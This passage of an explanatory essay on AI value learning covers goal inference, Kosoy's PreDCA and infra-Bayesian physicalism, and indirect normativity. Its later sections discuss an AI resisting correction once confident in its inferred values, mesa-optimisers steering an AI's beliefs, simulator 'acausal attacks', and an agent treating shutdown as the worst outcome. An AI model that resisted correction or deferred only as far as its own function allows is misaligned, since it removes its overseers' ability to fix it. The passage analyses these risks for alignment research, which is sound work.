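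Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If the grid contains only one piece, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter could tell some of them apart by adding other food or feeding the mouse first, but there would always be finer distinctions to test. A second mouse makes the first one's goal even harder to infer, because if the first moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

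Other researchers accept that a system can have several good descriptions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a theory of interpreting systems as having states that combine features of beliefs and desires. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), treating a system as an agent is optional, and there are in general many ways to do it. In practice, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers who study AI models are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs, so they remain very uncertain about both after observing its actions.

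In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B by asking it to move through grids to a target square. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the target. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and three quarters of those went towards the key.

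These moves fit a weak desire for keys, but they also fit a habit of assuming that a key is there for a reason. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the grid that included the positions of the model and its target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model represented its target and didn't just happen to move towards it. But the researchers knew what to look for, because they had given the model its goal.

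Precise definitions of goals and beliefs that could be used to measure an AI system are still future work for mathematicians, according to the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026). Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of agency as part of a method for finding the utility function of an AI's creators.

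## Finding the utility function of an AI's creators

Kosoy's plan is more selective than Oesterheld's formula, which gives weight to every pattern in the world. The AI looks in its model of the world for agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them are human, and pursues what those humans want. She called the plan *PreDCA*, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. If Anna built her robot this way, she wouldn't press a reward button or write a specification, so the robot would have neither to tamper with.

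To carry out the plan, the AI has to know which programs the universe is running, which of them are agents, and what those agents want. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published their theory of how to infer this, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Kosoy gave an overview of it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

### Which programs a universe runs

The theory treats Anna as a program that takes in everything she has seen and done so far and outputs her next action. Under this theory, the world contains Anna if and only if it runs this program.

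Suppose her program outputs either "wash" or "leave" on Monday evening. If the state of the kitchen on Tuesday depends on the output, the universe must be running the program, but if Tuesday would be the same either way, there is no sign that it is. The same test works for arithmetic. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post on the theory, a universe computes 7 × 9 if anything in it, such as a calculator's display or the number of objects in a 7 by 9 grid, depends on the answer.

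The dependence can be partial. Suppose the dishes are clean on Tuesday with probability 90% if Anna's program outputs "wash" and 20% if it outputs "leave", because her flatmate sometimes washes up. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this the program is running with a probability of at least the difference, 70%. The two forecasts overlap by 20 points for clean dishes and 10 points for dirty ones. In that 30% of cases, the result could be the same whatever the program outputs. In the other 70%, the dishes are clean if the program outputs "wash" and dirty if it outputs "leave".

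In general, a hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computations and physics. It covers pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state of the universe and y is a list that gives an output for every program the agent considers. Most of these lists contain errors, but the agent includes them because it doesn't know all the right outputs. The *bridge transform* adds a third item α, the set of lists that the physical facts don't rule out. A program is running if every list in α gives it the same output. In the kitchen example, α is {wash, leave} if Anna's program isn't running, and {wash} if it is running and outputs "wash".

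The transform Br(Θ) contains every distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) that passes two tests:

1. The list y always belongs to α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces each list y with another list s(y). Apply it, and discard the cases where s(y) isn't in α. Θ must allow what is left.

For example, the second test rejects the claim that Anna's program outputs "wash" but has only a 50% chance of running. The dishes are dirty only 10% of the time, so at least 40% of the time, the dishes are clean and the program isn't running. Changing the output to "leave" wouldn't affect the kitchen in those cases, so the dishes would still be clean at least 40% of the time. But according to Θ, they are clean only 20% of the time when the output is "leave".

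The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because Θ is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the set, without weighing the distributions against each other. (Loss is negative utility.) Kosoy says that ordinary probabilities would make the bridge transform useless, because nearly every program would always count as running. An agent can only ask whether the world depends on a program's output if it treats that output as undetermined.

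Kosoy and Appel prove their theorems about the transform for finite sets. They also prove that, under some conditions, the new theory gives an agent with a sharp boundary between itself and its environment the same expected loss as the standard theory. They have not proved that an agent using the theory would learn well, and they call their rule for what would happen under a different policy tentative.

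### Value over computations

In this theory, the loss depends only on what programs output (y) and which programs run (α), not on physical states. An agent that replaces classical physics with quantum physics therefore still has an input for its utility function, which is how the theory avoids ontological crises.

Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that wants diamonds. Its designers pick a theory of physics in which "diamond" is well defined and write a program that simulates it. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding steps of that program, and ordinary carbon atoms can run them as well as a computer can. Definitions based on classical and quantum physics might agree in our universe but disagree in others. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

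They suggest that human values aren't very different, because most of what people value could be defined in a "theory of people" implicit in their brains. Nobody has written down that theory, and the happiness of Anna's sister is much harder to specify than a crystal. PreDCA doesn't require anyone to specify either, since the AI is supposed to infer Anna's utility function. If her function and the robot's both take computations as input, the robot can then adopt hers unchanged, even though the two have different senses and limbs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that a shared domain also makes it trivial to define what it means for two agents to have the same values.

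### How rare it is to do as well

A program G counts as intelligent, relative to a given loss function, if few random policies would do as well. Kosoy and Appel define its score as

g = −log₂ Pr[loss(π) ≤ loss(G)]

where π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. Each extra bit means that half as many random policies match the program.

This definition takes the loss function as given. Inferring a program's utility function requires comparing many candidates U, and some will fit perfectly because they were made up to fit. Kosoy's method therefore weighs the rarity g against the description length of U. Suppose a market stall offers Anna four different items at a time, two of them red. She picks ten times and chooses a red item every time.

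| What Anna might want | Random policies that do at least as well | Bits earned | Bits to describe U | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Exactly the ten items she picked, in that order | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Nothing in particular | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything but red things | All | 0 | 7 | −7 |

The description lengths are invented, but the method does reject the degenerate planner-reward pairs. The second row is the greedy pair's reward function, which rewards Anna for doing whatever she did. If the baseline is a simplicity prior, as Kosoy and Appel suggest, the bits such a function gains for explaining her policy can never clearly exceed the bits needed to describe the function. A policy with an n-bit description turns up in about one in 2ⁿ draws from the prior, so no utility function can gain more than about n bits for explaining it.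 A reward function that contains the whole policy takes at least about n bits to describe.

The last row is the exact opposite of the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and simplicity can't separate such opposites. The score separates them because it relies on the normative assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. Oesterheld's posterior is also based on this assumption.

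The dishes example shows how the assumption can mislead the AI. On ten evenings Anna can wash the dishes or leave them, and she leaves them every time although she would prefer them clean. Under the utility function that favours clean dishes, every policy does at least as well as hers, so that function scores 0 bits. The function that favours dirty dishes scores 10 bits if all policies are equally likely. If each function takes 6 bits to describe, the net scores are −6 and 4, and the AI concludes that she likes the mess. A simplicity prior over policies reduces this error. "Always leave them" is so simple that it might have a probability of 1/16, in which case the function that favours dirty dishes would score only 4 bits, for a net score of −2. Both net scores would then be negative, so the AI would infer no goal from her behaviour.

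Supporters of the plan hope that the rest of Anna's behaviour will correct this error. A function that values a pleasant home might explain thousands of her other choices, and adding an exception for dishes would take extra bits. But if the exception takes 7 bits to describe and gains 10 by fitting her behaviour better, the best-scoring function will include it. The method would tend to filter out irregular mistakes but keep regular ones, such as procrastination.

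Kosoy does not assume that people are perfect agents. She suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. She also argues that her measure depends on more than outward behaviour. In her full model, an agent has a computer, and its policy covers both what it computes there and what it does in the world. The agent counts as present only if the universe runs those computations. The AI could therefore infer different utility functions for two people who leave the dishes for different reasons, as in Armstrong's proposal to look at people's mental comparisons. It would still have to decide which events in Anna's brain correspond to which computations.

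### Two objections to the measure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, develops the score into a general measure of how agent-like a policy is. A commenter objected that the strongest optimisers might score low. A short program can, in principle, search through every possible plan for the one that U ranks highest. If the general search takes 30 bits to describe and U takes 6, the program's policy takes about 36. The score before subtracting U's 6 bits can't exceed that length, so the net score is at most about 30, however good the program's plans are.

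Kosoy replied that the point was important but that she already knew about it, and that she regards the version with unlimited computing power as a toy model. A realistic measure would also count running time. An exhaustive search is short to write but impossibly slow, so it would then be much rarer among the random policies.

A second exchange was about whether an agent's policy determines its utility function. Kosoy had conjectured that it does under certain conditions, up to minor changes in the function. A reader asked whether one could alter the function in situations that the agent never gets into, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. If the agent never chooses some action, one can set the value of everything that would follow it to zero. For example, Anna never throws her plates out of the window, so her policy would look just as good if every future that began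 that way were worthless to her, even those in which she also saves a child. Kosoy suggested possible repairs, but another commenter gave a counterexample to a variant of the conjecture. The problem matters because a powerful AI is likely to bring about situations that its user never faced.

### Would the AI exist if this agent had acted otherwise?

Once the AI can recognise agents, it looks for its *precursors*. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. Anna is a precursor of her robot because she could have left it in its box. Her cat is also a precursor, since it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago.

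The definition excludes everyone whose existence depends on what the AI does. If the robot changed Anna's personality, only the Anna from before the change would count as a precursor. The robot therefore gains nothing by making her easier to please, and it can't outvote her by creating a million people who love paperclips. Many of the methods described earlier lack this protection.

This plan reduces flexibility, though. The AI infers Anna's utility function from what she did before the AI existed. If she changes her mind about something important ten years later, the change counts only to the extent that her earlier utility function gave weight to it. The plan therefore relies on people's present values leaving room for moral development.

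The theory also runs into trouble when a hypothesis makes it certain that Anna switches the robot on. Asking what would have happened if she hadn't then leads to a contradiction, so the theory gives no usable answer, even though she is the clearest example of a precursor. Kosoy hopes that such hypotheses will be too complex to matter, or that the AI can answer the question using a vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves Anna's choice open. Kosoy has sketched several ways to do this but hasn't settled on one.

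### Sorting humans from simulators

The AI must next decide which precursors to serve. Kosoy proposes a rough classifier that sorts them into three categories: benign (humans), irrelevant (non-human agents in the AI's real past, such as the cat), and malign (agents that might be simulating the AI).

Kosoy takes this last possibility seriously. She imagines a superintelligence in another universe that wants to influence ours. It simulates the AI's surroundings so that the AI can't tell whether it is in Anna's kitchen or in a copy. If the AI decides it is probably in a copy, it will try to please whoever runs the simulation. She calls this an *acausal attack* because the attacker needs no causal contact with our universe.

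Standard agents are especially vulnerable to such attacks. Their hypotheses must describe both the laws of physics and where in the universe the agent's camera is, and a simulator can make that location very easy to describe. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 50 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, a simplicity prior favours it by about 10¹⁵ to 1. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis doesn't need to specify where the camera is, because the bridge transform finds the AI by its source code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that attacks remain possible but the false hypotheses no longer have an overwhelming advantage.

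As a second defence, PreDCA has the AI discard any hypothesis containing a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This covers simulations, because whoever runs a simulation could have chosen not to and is therefore a precursor of the AI inside it. To classify precursors, the AI could use each agent's intelligence score, the computing power available to it and a very rough model of humans from neuroscience.

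The AI can serve Anna in particular, rather than everyone who has ever lived, by looking for the precursor closest to itself. Kosoy suggests imagining that the AI acts at random and measuring how much information about its actions reaches each agent. If the robot displayed one of 256 symbols at random, Anna would learn all 8 bits by reading it, while a neighbour who saw only a flicker through the curtains would learn almost nothing. The AI also checks how soon each agent's actions can affect it. Together, these tests would usually pick out the user, but Kosoy warns that a cleverly arranged simulation might put a malign agent in the user's place.

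### Combining the utility functions

The AI finally combines the utility functions of the humans it has identified and acts on the result. Under different hypotheses about the world, it may identify different people or infer different functions for the same person, so it has to combine these too. One of the two ways Kosoy mentions is to put the functions on a common scale and add them up, which requires choosing that scale, as does every other method that adds up utilities.

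The other method is a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability. The winner is a *maximal lottery*, a way of choosing a policy at random that no other policy would beat on average in a weighted majority vote. This avoids putting utilities on a common scale but ignores how much is at stake. Suppose A and B are the only policies. If a hypothesis with 60% of the weight slightly favours A, and one with 40% implies that A would be a catastrophe for Anna, A always wins.

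Kosoy lists three main concerns of her own. The definition of a precursor may have major holes, which only more mathematics can rule out. She has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. The AI is inherently "incorrigible", in the sense that once it is confident it has found the right people and the right function, it will defer to those people only as far as the function requires.

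This last concern is the fully updated deference problem again. If a PreDCA agent wrongly concluded that Anna likes dirty dishes, it might let her correct it only if the correction would leave the dishes dirtier. Kosoy replies that corrigibility is poorly specified, and that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. Those tools would have to work before the AI became confident enough to resist correction.

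### Errors in the learning process

Kosoy argued that PreDCA could also deal with *mesa-optimisers*, programs with goals of their own that emerge inside an AI during training. In her design, the AI learns only hypotheses and calculates the best policy from them. A hostile program could therefore influence the AI only by being part of a hypothesis. It would look like a simulator there, and the classifier would catch it.

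A commenter pointed out that a real AI can't check every hypothesis, so it will use complicated shortcuts to update them. A mesa-optimiser could be hidden in those shortcuts and could steer the AI towards a hypothesis in which Anna is slightly but importantly wrong, without appearing in any hypothesis itself.

Kosoy answered that the AI would not rely on such shortcuts. It would use a learning algorithm that has been proven, or at least conjectured, to very probably find the true hypothesis eventually. The commenter accepted this. The reply answers the objection, but it makes PreDCA a plan for an AI that nobody knows how to build. Kosoy notes that modern deep reinforcement learning may have no clear line between learning hypotheses and choosing actions, so her argument about where mesa-optimisers can appear doesn't transfer easily to existing systems.

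Kosoy also has a conjecture that might make the classifier unnecessary. If the AI and Anna live in the same universe, can observe each other's actions, and start from similar assumptions, perhaps they must end up with compatible beliefs. A false hypothesis could then mislead the AI only if it would also convince Anna. Kosoy isn't sure whether the theorem would require the two to have similar utility functions to begin with. If it would, she says, the argument may be a "useless tautology", since it would assume the alignment it was meant to produce.

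### Worlds worse than nothing

The bridge transform sets only a lower limit on the probability that a program is running. For Anna's program, it allows any probability from 70% to 100%. Kosoy and Appel chose this because a closer look at physics might always reveal that another program is running.

Suppose an agent values a world with nobody in it at 0, and a world running a program that amounts to Anna's sister in agony at −50. The agent can never rule out that this program is running somewhere unseen. Since it plans for the worst case, it values the empty world at −50 too, so it has no reason to prevent the agony.

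The theory can therefore represent only preferences for which running more programs is never worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. It implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world is never bad, whatever happens there. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, which is undesirable in a machine that people may want to switch off.

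Most people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to it. She and Appel argued that an AI with the user's preferences adjusted to fit the principle would do nearly as well as possible in all probable cases. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destruction and something worse, but only after something else had already failed. It could also go wrong when several users disagree. The AI might give each of them a separate world and overlook that Alice's world contains atrocities against a copy of Bob. Their argument offers little comfort to people whose main concern is preventing extreme suffering, because the theory can't express that concern.

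*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction. It calls the original transform "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one, which starts from only those distributions in Br(Θ) under which as little as possible is running. For Anna's program, the conservative transform gives 70% instead of a range. An agent that uses it can count the empty world as 0 and the agony as −50. The post proves that the results are still consistent in the sense the theory needs. In particular, a hypothesis can't assign high confidence to a program's output unless something in the universe depends on it. Kosoy and Appel originally considered a similar step and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, because more precise knowledge of physics would no longer always give more precise knowledge of what is running.

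### From PreDCA to superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the plan *physicalist superimitation*. Kosoy describes it as a hypothesised protocol for reliably learning a user's values and acting on them. In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her spouse, who has also worked on the theory, calls the plan promising but thinks it matters mainly as a proof of concept, and that other researchers are more likely to borrow single components than to build the whole. That seems fair, since the theorems concern the bridge transform, while the steps from precursors to assistance are only sketched, and no one has reported testing them even in a toy world.

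Kosoy's group, CORAL, also has a plan called *computational superimitation*. One critic worried that its inventors might build a superintelligence based on it even though very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them. Kosoy answered that she does hope to build one eventually, but only after the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested the assumptions on scaled-down models. She would also do so only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause, leaving no time to wait for stronger evidence.

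### Asking what a person would conclude

While PreDCA infers Anna's values from how she has lived, Christiano's *indirect normativity* defines them as what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time. Someone first makes a detailed record of her, such as measurements of her brain. A formula is used to select the simplest mathematical model that reproduces the record. The modelled Anna is then placed in a pleasant simulated environment with a powerful computer, and the utility function is whatever she finally writes down. Running this process would take far too much computation, so the AI has to estimate the answer, as a mathematician might estimate a quantity too large to calculate.

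Tamsin Leake's *QACI* (question-answer counterfactual interval) uses a person's written answers instead of brain measurements. Anna receives a file with a question, works on it for, say, a day, and saves her answer in a second file. The formula describes what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. In her answer, Anna can request another counterfactual day to work on a further question, so a single real day can stand in for years of reflection.

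Neither definition has to score Anna as an agent or assume that she is good at getting what she wants. If she procrastinates, she can say so and write down that she prefers clean dishes. The normative assumption is that her conclusions under these odd conditions are the ones that count. In QACI, each day's Anna also has to pass on the task faithfully. If she does so 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 days has only a 37% chance of staying on course.

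Both definitions must also pick out the right record among everything in the world that could count as a copy of it, and a simplicity prior again favours whichever copy is easiest to describe. If the real record takes 100 bits to locate and a simulator puts another copy where 60 bits are enough, the formula gives the simulator's copy about a trillion times as much weight, and the answer in that copy may not be Anna's.
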